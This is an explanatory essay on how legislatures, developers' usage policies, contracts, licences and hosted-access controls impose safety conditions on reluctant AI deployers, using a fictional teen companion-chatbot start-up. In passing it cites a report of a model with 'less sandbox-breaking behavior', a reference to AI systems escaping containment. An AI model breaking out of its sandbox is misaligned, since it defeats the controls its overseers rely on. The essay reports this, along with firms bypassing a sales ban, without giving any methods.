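# Imposing Safety Conditions on Reluctant AI Deployers

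## Who sets conditions, who must meet them, and what counts as imposed

A safety condition on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a requirement that limits how someone may use the system, or that makes its use depend on a safeguard, test, record or report. Much commercial use of AI is now subject to such conditions. A clinic that builds a symptom checker on a commercial model must follow the model-maker's rules about medical advice, and a company that offers a companion chatbot to Californians must meet the state's rules on suicide prevention. The organisation that must meet a condition often had no say in its wording, and sometimes objects to it. Whether the condition can be enforced against an unwilling organisation depends on who set it and what that party can do if the organisation ignores it.

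### The parties and what they ask for

The *developer* is the organisation that trains an AI model and supplies it to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own product, service or operations. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it deploys its own models in ChatGPT. There is often a *cloud company* between them, which runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. The *regulator* here can mean any of several public bodies. In California, for instance, the legislature writes the chatbot statutes and the Attorney General can sue under them.

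Most developers publish a *usage policy*, a standard list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept as part of the contract. The policy still applies when customers buy through an intermediary. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach its model, Claude, through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and the end users of products that include Claude.

Terminology varies between sources. California's statutes use "operator" and OpenAI's documentation uses "developer" for roughly what "deployer" means above. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model, whether by further training or by building software around it, but not for firms that use a model unchanged. Both kinds of firm are deployers, but a firm that modifies a model can remove its safety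 features, which can defeat rules that bind only the original developer.

Conditions take several forms. The simplest is a forbidden use, such as Anthropic's ban on customers designing weapons with its models. A required safeguard is something the deployer must add to the product, such as a check on the user's age. Human oversight means that a person must review a decision. Under Anthropic's policy, when a model recommends refusing someone a loan, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before the lender acts. Monitoring means watching how people use the system. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, for firms that build products for minors on its models, lists monitoring among the reasonable steps, with a route for escalating high-risk conversations. Reporting means sending information to someone outside the firm. Under SB 243, a 2025 California statute reprinted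 in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), companies offering companion chatbots must from July 2027 tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to crisis services.

### One condition, four routes

Suppose a start-up called Larkspur, a fictional firm subject to real rules, builds a companion chatbot for teenagers. Larkspur has no model of its own and pays for *hosted access*, meaning that the model runs on computers controlled by the model's developer or a cloud company, which can monitor the traffic and withdraw the service. The two safeguards at issue are checking users' ages and referring users who talk about suicide to a crisis service.

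The developer and Larkspur might negotiate the safeguards as a contract clause. The developer, keen to have Larkspur as a showcase customer, first asks for a government identity document from every user. Larkspur replies that many fourteen-year-olds have none. They compromise on the age signal from the user's phone, a facial age estimate for people who sign up on the web, and a crisis line users can reach from inside the chat.

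Or Larkspur might announce the safeguards on its website before anyone has asked. Character.AI, a real companion-chatbot company, did something similar in the autumn of 2025, when it said it would stop letting under-18s hold back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Companies can also make pledges at a government's invitation. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord as voluntary; President Trump called it "morally binding".

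The developer's standard terms are a third route, though their wording is surprisingly loose. Anthropic's policy requires products serving minors to follow separate guidelines, under which organisations "should" add safety features that "may include" age verification, content filtering and monitoring. The only "must" that applies to the product itself is that users be told they are talking to an AI. OpenAI asks for age checks where the law requires them or where they otherwise suit the product. Neither company's terms explicitly mention referral to a crisis line, though monitoring and escalation come close. A firm in Larkspur's position would have to work out for itself how much the terms require.

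A statute leaves less room. SB 243 already bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a hotline or text line. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everybody. If Larkspur finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an operator checking ages in an app mostly relies on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes along. On the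 web, it has to meet a standard that the Attorney General is still finalising, and the proposed version treats a user's own declaration of age as insufficient. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties, including the crisis protocol for children, start that July.

These routes overlap. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that SB 243's reporting duty requires logs good enough to count referrals, and that a company using someone else's chatbot will probably have to talk to its vendor and perhaps amend the service agreement. The company and its vendor can negotiate who does the work of meeting the duty, but not the duty itself.

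### Imposed, negotiated, voluntary

An *imposed condition* applies whether or not the deployer agrees with it, and the deployer had no real part in setting its content. A *negotiated condition* is one whose content the parties bargained over and could have changed. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise an organisation makes on its own initiative or at a government's invitation, without a legal duty to make it. Larkspur's age check can be any of the three, because the labels describe how a condition arose, not how strict it is.

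On these definitions, a statute such as SB 1119 is imposed on an individual deployer even when its industry helped to draft it. SB 1119 went through months of talks. In April 2026 the state's main business lobby, in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but welcomed the legislature as the place where everyone has "a seat at the table". Buffy Wicks, one of the legislators behind the bill, says in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that they negotiated with stakeholders and "held the line" on the essentials. But a lobby group can only argue for changes, not veto a bill, and a start-up that took no part in the talks did not even do that. Larkspur still benefits from a concession it did not ask for, because operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the independent audits until 2032.

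Standard terms accepted with a click are harder to classify. Larkspur's founder ticks a box after reading perhaps half the text. The click makes a contract, but Larkspur agreed to the terms as a bundle, not to the age checks specifically. Nobody offered to discuss the clause on minors, and no reply from Larkspur would have changed it, so the clause is imposed.

The EU's Data Act draws the line elsewhere. It protects businesses against unfair terms in contracts about data when the other side has "unilaterally imposed" them. According to *Unfair contractual terms*, a guide by Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that handles the Act, a term counts as imposed only if the weaker party tried to negotiate by asking for a change and could not influence the content. In a dispute, the side that proposed the term has to prove that it was not imposed. Larkspur clicked to accept without asking for a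 change, which would count against it under this test. It would have been in a better position if it had emailed to ask for a change and been refused.

The Data Act's test decides whether an unfair term is binding, and a refused request gives a court evidence to examine. But a customer's failure to ask for special wording is poor evidence of who held the power, because small customers rarely bother to ask large suppliers for it. Whether a request could have succeeded is a better guide to power, though it is harder to prove. The answer can differ between customers of the same developer. Anthropic says that it may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, so a clause that is fixed for Larkspur may be negotiable for a ministry.

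A settlement signed under pressure from a lawsuit can be negotiated or imposed, depending on whether the firm could change the terms. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The terms were not immediately available. Suppose Larkspur settled a similar case, under heavy pressure, by promising age checks. If its lawyers could strike out a sentence and propose another, the condition is negotiated, however much the firm disliked taking part. If the other side presented a finished text and refused to change a word, the condition is imposed, even though Larkspur signed. The same test applies to a settlement with a regulator. Similarly, Character.AI's limits on teenagers were a voluntary commitment because no law obliged the company to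 make them, even though it announced them while families were suing it.

The last case is the customer who refuses a term and loses the service. Suppose the developer finds a high rate of violations in Larkspur's traffic and asks it to install the recommended safeguards, and Larkspur declines. Under Anthropic's guidelines, the developer may then suspend or terminate the account. The condition was imposed, since Larkspur had no part in setting it, but the developer did not get the safeguards. Larkspur still does not check users' ages and can continue this way with another model. A contract term binds a deployer that disagrees with it only while the deployer wants the service, and some reluctant customers, such as the US Department of War in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, have considerable bargaining power. A deployer that rejects the terms at the outset is a different case, because it was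 never subject to them.

### Binding on paper, and in practice

A legally binding condition may not change what a deployer does. Anthropic says it will periodically audit organisations serving minors and may ask for the recommended safeguards where the violation rate is high. A firm with a low rate could run for a long time with a token age check, or none, before anyone raised the matter. A condition also changes nothing if the deployer would have done the same without it. AP notes that the companies behind the White House accord were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had previously promised them. A condition's effect is best judged against what the deployer would otherwise have done, which is seldom easy to establish.

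Companies can also change their conduct without any duty to do so, as Character.AI did when it announced limits on minors. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, called the announcement a step in the right direction, and a technology trade association executive placed it in the media industry's tradition of regulating itself. A year later the company was bankrupt and looking for a buyer, and in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court for protections in any sale. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives their reasons: the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and a purchaser could reverse them. A report for Virginia's legislature, Virginia Division of Legislative Services'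 *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), is more pessimistic about voluntary commitments in general, concluding that they did little about the harms of social media, a different but closely analogous industry.

### Four questions about any condition

How far a condition will hold against a reluctant deployer depends on the answers to four questions. For Larkspur, those answers differ between the developer's terms and the statute, even where both require the same safeguard.

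1. *Who has authority to set the condition?* The developer's authority comes from its control of the model and from the contract, so it reaches customers and those who build on their accounts, and nobody else. California's comes from its power to make law, and it reaches anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state.

2. *Who can see a breach?* With hosted access the developer can see conversations, and in its Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* the company says that it monitors traffic for violations. A chat in which a suicidal teenager gets no referral would leave a trace there. A missing age check might not, because the check happens on Larkspur's sign-up page or on the user's phone. The state sees less from day to day. Larkspur is too small for the audits, so the Attorney General would depend on complaints, for which the office must open a public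 channel by 2028, and on what comes out in lawsuits. If Larkspur ran a model with *open weights*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer would see nothing at all.

3. *Who can punish it?* The developer can warn the firm, then suspend or close its account, which for a product built on one model may be worse than a fine. Under SB 1119 public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent failure that affected 2,000 teenagers could therefore cost as much as $10 million. Families can also sue for actual harm.

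4. *How easily can the deployer leave?* Exit means changing supplier, model or jurisdiction. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would gain Larkspur little, since both ask for similar things. Open weights would free it from a hosted developer's monitoring but not from the statute. Nor would it help to move the office to another state while keeping Californian users. Leaving California's market altogether is possible, but the places to go are getting fewer. Colorado has an age-estimation rule for chatbots, and New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that, as reported by LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, requires several methods of age assurance from January 2027. Larkspur could also stop serving teenagers, in which case SB 1119 would ask of it only the age check and a published account of how the check works. For a company whose product is a chatbot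 for teenagers, that amounts to closing.

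## Binding a deployer through contract and licence terms

A usage policy binds a customer only if the customer accepts a contract that makes the policy one of its terms. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. It binds Larkspur to a policy that its founder only partly read and that nobody offered to discuss.

### From a click to a duty

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement starts when the customer first consents electronically or first accesses the service, whichever happens earlier, so a company that sends the model a single request has agreed. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer can accept by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the service. Once the agreement starts, an Anthropic customer must comply with the usage policy when using the service and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about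 its compliance.

The policies forbid much that the law allows. Anthropic rules out "erotic chats" and "battlefield management". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) rules out "real money gambling" and "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A bookmaker that uses OpenAI's services for gambling is therefore in breach even if it operates legally. It can look for another supplier or ask OpenAI for an exception, which the company says it may grant to particular partners case by case.

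Courts commonly read an ambiguous standard term against the party that wrote it. The customer also gives up this argument, because Anthropic's terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter, although Anthropic wrote them. Larkspur would therefore have a harder time arguing that guidelines saying it "should" add safety features only recommend them.

### Terms that change later

The terms that bind a customer can also change after it accepts them. Anthropic may update its commercial terms at any time, and the changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or notifies the customer. Updates that respond to a change in the law apply immediately. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures, so the customer cannot change the terms alone. A customer that dislikes the new version is bound by it unless it terminates the contract, which it may do at any time without giving a reason.

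Developers often revise their terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revised policy that took effect that September, and *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, dates the current version to November 12, 2026. A firm that signed up in the summer of 2025 has therefore been under three versions. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen updates since February 2021. Some loosened the rules. In late 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register. The latest update, in force since November 20, 2026, requires services to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

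Customers that negotiated express permissions have more protection, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that such permissions in existing agreements continue to apply. They still have to monitor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which prevail over a customer's own agreement if the two conflict. Government agencies that buy through a reseller can get firmer terms, since both OpenAI and Anthropic by default fix the policies as they stood at the start of the deal. Other customers have mainly agreed to let the developer write the rules.

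### Terms passed down the supply chain

Many deployers never deal directly with the developer. Suppose Larkspur uses Claude through Amazon's cloud and sells its chatbot to a chain of youth clubs. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, so the developer needs a contract at each step that passes on its safety conditions.

Anthropic contracts directly with customers who use its models through another company's cloud. Its terms for Claude on Google's cloud bound Google's customers to a usage policy that Anthropic could update (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic did the same on Amazon's cloud, where Amazon helped it monitor compliance by passing back usage data, such as the volume of traffic or whether someone had submitted harmful content.

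Contract terms can also make the customer responsible for its users. In May 2024, Anthropic asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. Its current terms drop that phrase. They require both customers and users to follow the policy when using the service, and they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's agreement similarly covers people who reach its models through a customer's application.

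Vendors then copy the duty into their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, by which the vendor's customer accepts "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. If Larkspur used this clause, the youth clubs would be agreeing to terms that Anthropic may change next month and that Larkspur doesn't control. Whether Anthropic could sue the clubs would depend on whether a court thought the clause was meant to benefit Anthropic. In practice, providers can put pressure on the vendor. OpenAI, for instance, may ask its customer to suspend an offending user, and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow.

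If an injured person sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the customer must pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment, even if a user committed the breach. This duty is called an indemnity, and it has exceptions for Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. The indemnity gives Larkspur a reason to care what happens in the youth clubs, though a start-up may be unable to pay a large claim.

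### Conditions and promises

What a developer can do about a breach depends partly on whether American copyright law treats the broken term as a *condition* or a *covenant*. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright, such as copying a program. A condition limits that permission, so a user who ignores one infringes by copying. A covenant is an ordinary promise. A user who breaks one still has permission to copy, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

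A copyright owner that proves infringement can ask a court to order the infringer to stop and, if it registered the work in time, can collect statutory damages without proving any loss. It can also sue people with whom it has no contract. A claim for breach of contract, by contrast, can be brought only against those who made the promise, and it normally yields compensation for what the owner lost.

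*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows how a licence term can become a condition. Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer* recounts that the plaintiff published software under an open-source licence, the Artistic License, and the defendant built it into a commercial product without following the terms. The trial court thought the licence so broad that breaking its terms created no liability for infringement, and refused an injunction. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed and sent the case back. Campbell (2008) explains that the licence's wording decided the appeal. It granted the rights to copy, modify and distribute the software "provided that" the user met the conditions, and courts generally read that phrase as creating a condition. It did not matter that the software was free because, according to Stanford CIS (2008), the court accepted that a copyright owner can have economic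 interests other than payment, such as ensuring that the licence stays with the work.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limited when breaking a licence term counts as copyright infringement. Blizzard barred players of its online game *World of Warcraft* from using bots, programs that play the game for them. A man named Donnelly sold a bot called Glider. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), Blizzard sent lawyers to his home to demand that he stop. Donnelly then went to court for a declaration that he was not infringing. Blizzard argued that a player who ran a bot broke the licence, which made the copy of the game in the computer's working memory infringing and Glider's maker liable for contributing to the infringement.

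The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, agreed that the players had broken the licence but found that they had not infringed copyright, because the ban on bots had too little to do with copying. *MDY v. BLIZZARD* (Terekhov, 2010) quotes the court's explanation that otherwise a software owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement". Reed Smith (2010) adds that Donnelly's side still lost on another ground, because Glider evaded the game's detection system and so violated the law against circumventing technical protections.

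Most safety conditions resemble the ban on bots more than the Artistic License. A duty to check users' ages, or to have a person review a loan refusal, is unrelated to copying, modifying or distributing software. A developer could write "provided that" before each duty and still fail under *MDY*. With hosted access, the customer never copies the model, because it runs on someone else's computers.

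A developer can recover little for the broken promise itself. Suppose Larkspur paid Anthropic $40,000 over the past year and never installed the required age checks. Anthropic would struggle to show any loss, and even if it could, its own standard terms would exclude lost profits and limit its damages to $40,000. That limit does not apply to the indemnity, but until a family sues Anthropic, a court may make Larkspur pay almost nothing for the breach. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for wilful misconduct, which might include a deployer that has read the policy and openly refuses to follow it.

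Both companies also send most disputes to private arbitration, so a disagreement over a usage policy may never produce a public judgment. The first sanction customers feel is losing access, which a developer can impose without proving that it suffered any loss.

### The argument that the terms are a mirage

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that the trouble goes deeper than remedies. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably own no copyright in the things whose use they are trying to restrict. The argument has these steps:

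1. A licence has the force of copyright only if the licensor holds a copyright. Anyone may copy an unprotected work, so there is no permission to attach conditions to.
2. Developers hold no copyright in what their models produce. American law requires a human author, and most developers disclaim the outputs or assign them to the customer anyway.
3. Developers probably hold none in *model weights* either. These are the trained numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. An automated process sets them, and even if a human counted as their author, they work like a procedure, which copyright does not protect.
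4. The substitutes are weak. A developer might call the weights a database of its training data, but it seldom has a strong claim to own that data. It might point to passages that the model has memorised, but developers try to prevent memorisation and tend to argue in court that it is rare or impossible.
5. Contract law fills only part of the gap. It binds only those who agreed, and courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. Lawyers call this *preemption*.
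6. Other laws, such as those against hacking and against circumventing technical protections, are unlikely to help much.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers should rely more on technical measures and that legislators should ban harmful uses by statute instead of trusting private terms. They admit they are ambivalent about this, because the weakness of such terms would free competitors and researchers from bad ones but would also undermine good ones.

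They find support in developers' conduct. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, though there were many breaches to pursue. People were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, clearly breaching the licences, but San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that did this. Meta did send takedown notices in 2023 to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company with a good claim might still decline to sue its users because of the cost or publicity.

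Step 3 is the most open to dispute. People choose, filter and weight the training data, and a developer could argue that these choices make it an author, much as a photographer is an author despite using a camera. The likely reply is that developers make these choices to improve performance, which brings back the objection that weights are functional. Henderson and Lemley rightly qualify their claims here with "likely" and "probably".

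A second reply accepts steps 1 to 4 and relies on contract. Preemption applies to terms that restrict copying, and a promise to check ages does not restrict copying. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition to fare worse than responsible-use terms. Their argument is thus most damaging to the ban on training rival models, which both Anthropic and OpenAI impose, and to licences on weights that anyone can download. A direct customer such as Larkspur has made an actual promise, which would remain a promise even if nobody owned the weights. The developer's difficulty with Larkspur, as described above, is that it could recover little in damages if the promise were broken.

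Legislatures can also fill gaps left by copyright. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large AI providers to contractually oblige licensees to keep a system's ability to mark generated content as AI-made. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of misplaced faith in private terms. But the licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it would apply whether or not anyone owned the weights. The Act imposes this duty only for the narrow condition of keeping the marking ability.

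In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to have copyright, which strengthens step 2 and gives some support to step 3. Also in 2025, a federal judge in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI models on copyrighted books was an "exceedingly transformative" fair use. That ruling concerns a developer's right to learn from other people's work and gives the developer no ownership of the resulting weights.

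### Use restrictions on open weights

Licence terms matter most when the developer publishes the weights, because the licence is then almost the only control it has over deployers. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence, with an acceptable use policy that bans a list of high-risk uses. The licence also barred customers from using the model to improve other language models, a ban Meta dropped a year later with Llama 3.1. The Responsible AI Licences, known as OpenRAIL, are standard licences that anyone can attach to a model. One of them forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results.

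These licences depend on each recipient passing the terms on. Google's licence for its open model Gemma, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), requires anyone who distributes the model, or a model derived from it, to include a copy of the agreement. If copyright covers weights, this is the sort of duty a court would enforce under *Jacobsen*, because it applies to distribution. The ban on medical advice is closer to Blizzard's ban on bots.

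Licences that restrict how a model may be used have become common. In September 2022, 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By April 2025, about 19% of the roughly 605,000 models in one large count had a licence written specially for machine learning. This category is broader than OpenRAIL, and its licences usually limit use.

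That count comes from Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025). *From Hugging Face to GitHub* measures what happens to the terms afterwards and calls the loss of obligations along the way "license drift". The researchers collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They used a program to check that the code called the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They then compared the licences of the remaining 136,375 software repositories with those of the models each repository used.

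Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In 109,214 of these, the model had a machine-learning licence and the repository had a *permissive* licence, which requires little beyond crediting the author. Machine-learning licences carried over into the repository only 0.4% of the time.

The 35.5% is a share of links, not of projects, so a project that calls four restricted models can count four times. The figure also depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a conflict. When they applied the compatibility rules of an earlier study to the same stage, the rate was 1.1%, and with the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to the older rules, which were designed for ordinary software and overlook the special terms of AI licences. On their reading, an application must include the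 model's original terms even if its own code is under another licence.

That reading is reasonable for an application that ships the weights, but more doubtful for a few hundred lines of code that make the user's computer download Llama from Hugging Face, where the licence is posted. The study also did not look at what anybody used the models for, so a hospital scheduling tool with the wrong licence file counts as a conflict, while a tool that gives forbidden medical advice under the right licence does not. The study does establish that the next person to pick up the code will often find no sign of the restrictions, which is a serious fault in a system that relies on each recipient to inform the next.

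Many of these conflicts may be due to carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues found that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts at this stage, and they suggest convenience and limited awareness among the causes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which examined 2 million models on Hugging Face, found the same shift towards permissive licences when people build one model from another. The original models tend to carry Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licences, while the models built from them tend to carry more permissive ones. The paper offers a less charitable explanation, that pressure towards openness seems to outweigh the fear of being sued, as would be expected if nobody sues.

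A hosting platform can still use a licence to justify a takedown. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* records that Hugging Face staff cited Section 4 of the underlying project's licence when they publicly explained a takedown in 2023. They did not need a judge to decide whether copyright covers model weights, because the company controls its own site, though it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

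## Enforcing conditions by controlling access to the model

Hugging Face could take down a project without going to court because it runs the site. A developer that hosts its own model is in an even stronger position, because every request goes to computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company working with it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen the traffic, choose its customers and close accounts. None of this depends on whether copyright covers model weights or on what a court would award for breach of contract.

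### Training, safeguards and policy

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usual set-up in August 2026, when it ruled on the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

The first is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, so the model declines some requests regardless of who sends them. Training also affects how good the model is at particular tasks, and a customer cannot break a rule by using a skill the model lacks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic held back its newest models' gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving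 the design of language models.

The next safeguards run while people are using the model. They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Fable 5.2, the most capable Claude model that anyone can buy, programs called classifiers sort requests by risk. They block requests for most biology research, for code that exploits security flaws, and for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The safeguards also look for misuse that shows up only across many requests.

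The last layer is the usage policy, the only one of the three that needs the customer's cooperation.

The software layers work best on conditions about what the model writes. If Larkspur's chatbot started a sexual conversation with a teenager, the model might refuse to continue or a classifier might flag the exchange. But no classifier can detect whether a loan officer read the model's recommendation before refusing a loan. To enforce a condition like this one, or Larkspur's age checks, the developer has only the policy and the threat of closing the account.

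Software can enforce some other conditions that a contract probably could not. Henderson and Lemley expected bans on training rival models to fare badly in court. Anthropic now relies heavily on technical measures against *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The company says the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security.

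### Closing an account

A developer's harshest sanction is to cut a customer off. OpenAI did this without going to court in November 2025, when it suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker that sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma. Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had found that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes at length and explain how to light matches. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG reported on November 14 that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. OpenAI repeated this publicly the following week, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

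FoloToy pulled its toys from sale and promised a safety audit of all its products. Meanwhile, AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy resumed sales after a week-long audit, and the web portal where customers choose the bear's model offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that neither OpenAI nor FoloToy replied when asked whether OpenAI had officially restored access.

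The suspension had some effect. FoloToy says it strengthened its content moderation and child-safety rules, although Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from dropping GPT-4o, the older model behind the worst conversations. This took less than a month, much faster than a lawsuit would have been.

The suspension also had clear limits. Outside researchers prompted it by buying a toy and talking to it, although the conversations had passed through OpenAI's own service. Landymore adds that the bear gave the advice about knives, pills and matches in tests where it ran on a model from another company, Mistral, so OpenAI had no power to withdraw that model. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, called the removal of one product "a good step but far from a systemic fix".

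### Choosing customers in advance

A developer can also refuse access before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's terms already barred customers in certain countries, including China, but companies there could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the bar to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two reasons: Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they might use Claude to improve rival models.

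This condition concerns who the customer is, so a customer cannot meet it by behaving well. If a games company in Shenzhen bought 60% of Larkspur, Larkspur would lose access to Claude, even if it had a perfect safety record and all its staff were in California.

Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-controlled firms was the first time a US AI company had limited sales in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions, and giving up that much suggests Anthropic is probably serious about the condition. Even so, some of the barred firms kept using Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Their methods reportedly break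 Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law, so Anthropic has to find and close the accounts itself, without help from prosecutors. It has stepped up its efforts to do so.

Developers can also vet customers by their intended use. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Ordinary customers seem to lose little from these safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

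Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security teams apply for access. Since October 2026 the programme has had three levels of access and covers Mythos and some of the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It is open only to paying customers, including those who use Claude through a linked cloud account or another company's product.

Vetting avoids much of the trouble of enforcement. If a security firm will not explain its work, Anthropic withholds the restricted capabilities and does not have to prove a breach or close an account. But Anthropic cannot tell from vetting what an approved firm's employees will do later, or whether someone has stolen their passwords, so it keeps monitoring approved customers.

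### Where the model runs

These powers depend on whose computers run the model. A developer has all of them on its own service and keeps most of them when a cloud company resells access. For example, Claude customers on Microsoft's cloud can apply for the Cyber Verification Program by linking their cloud subscription to an account in Anthropic's verification portal. As on Amazon's cloud, though, the developer may depend on the reseller for some information about customers.

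On an isolated customer system, the customer or its contractor runs the model on computers that the developer cannot reach, as the US military does with its version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see prompts on that system or change or shut down the model. The model on such a system also stays the same until the customer installs a new version. With open weights, anyone can run the model on computers the developer cannot reach, including people the developer will never identify.

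| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Prompts and responses, unless the customer has a privacy arrangement | Individual requests, using safeguards it can update | One customer's account, or the model for everyone |
| Cloud reseller | Much the same, partly through data from the cloud company | Individual requests, using similar safeguards | The same, though it may need the cloud company's help |
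| Isolated customer system | Only what the customer chooses to report | Only what training leads the model to refuse | Nothing already delivered, though it can refuse to supply the next model |
| Open weights | Nothing | Only what training left out or leads the model to refuse, and users can change this | Nothing already downloaded, though it can keep the next model private |

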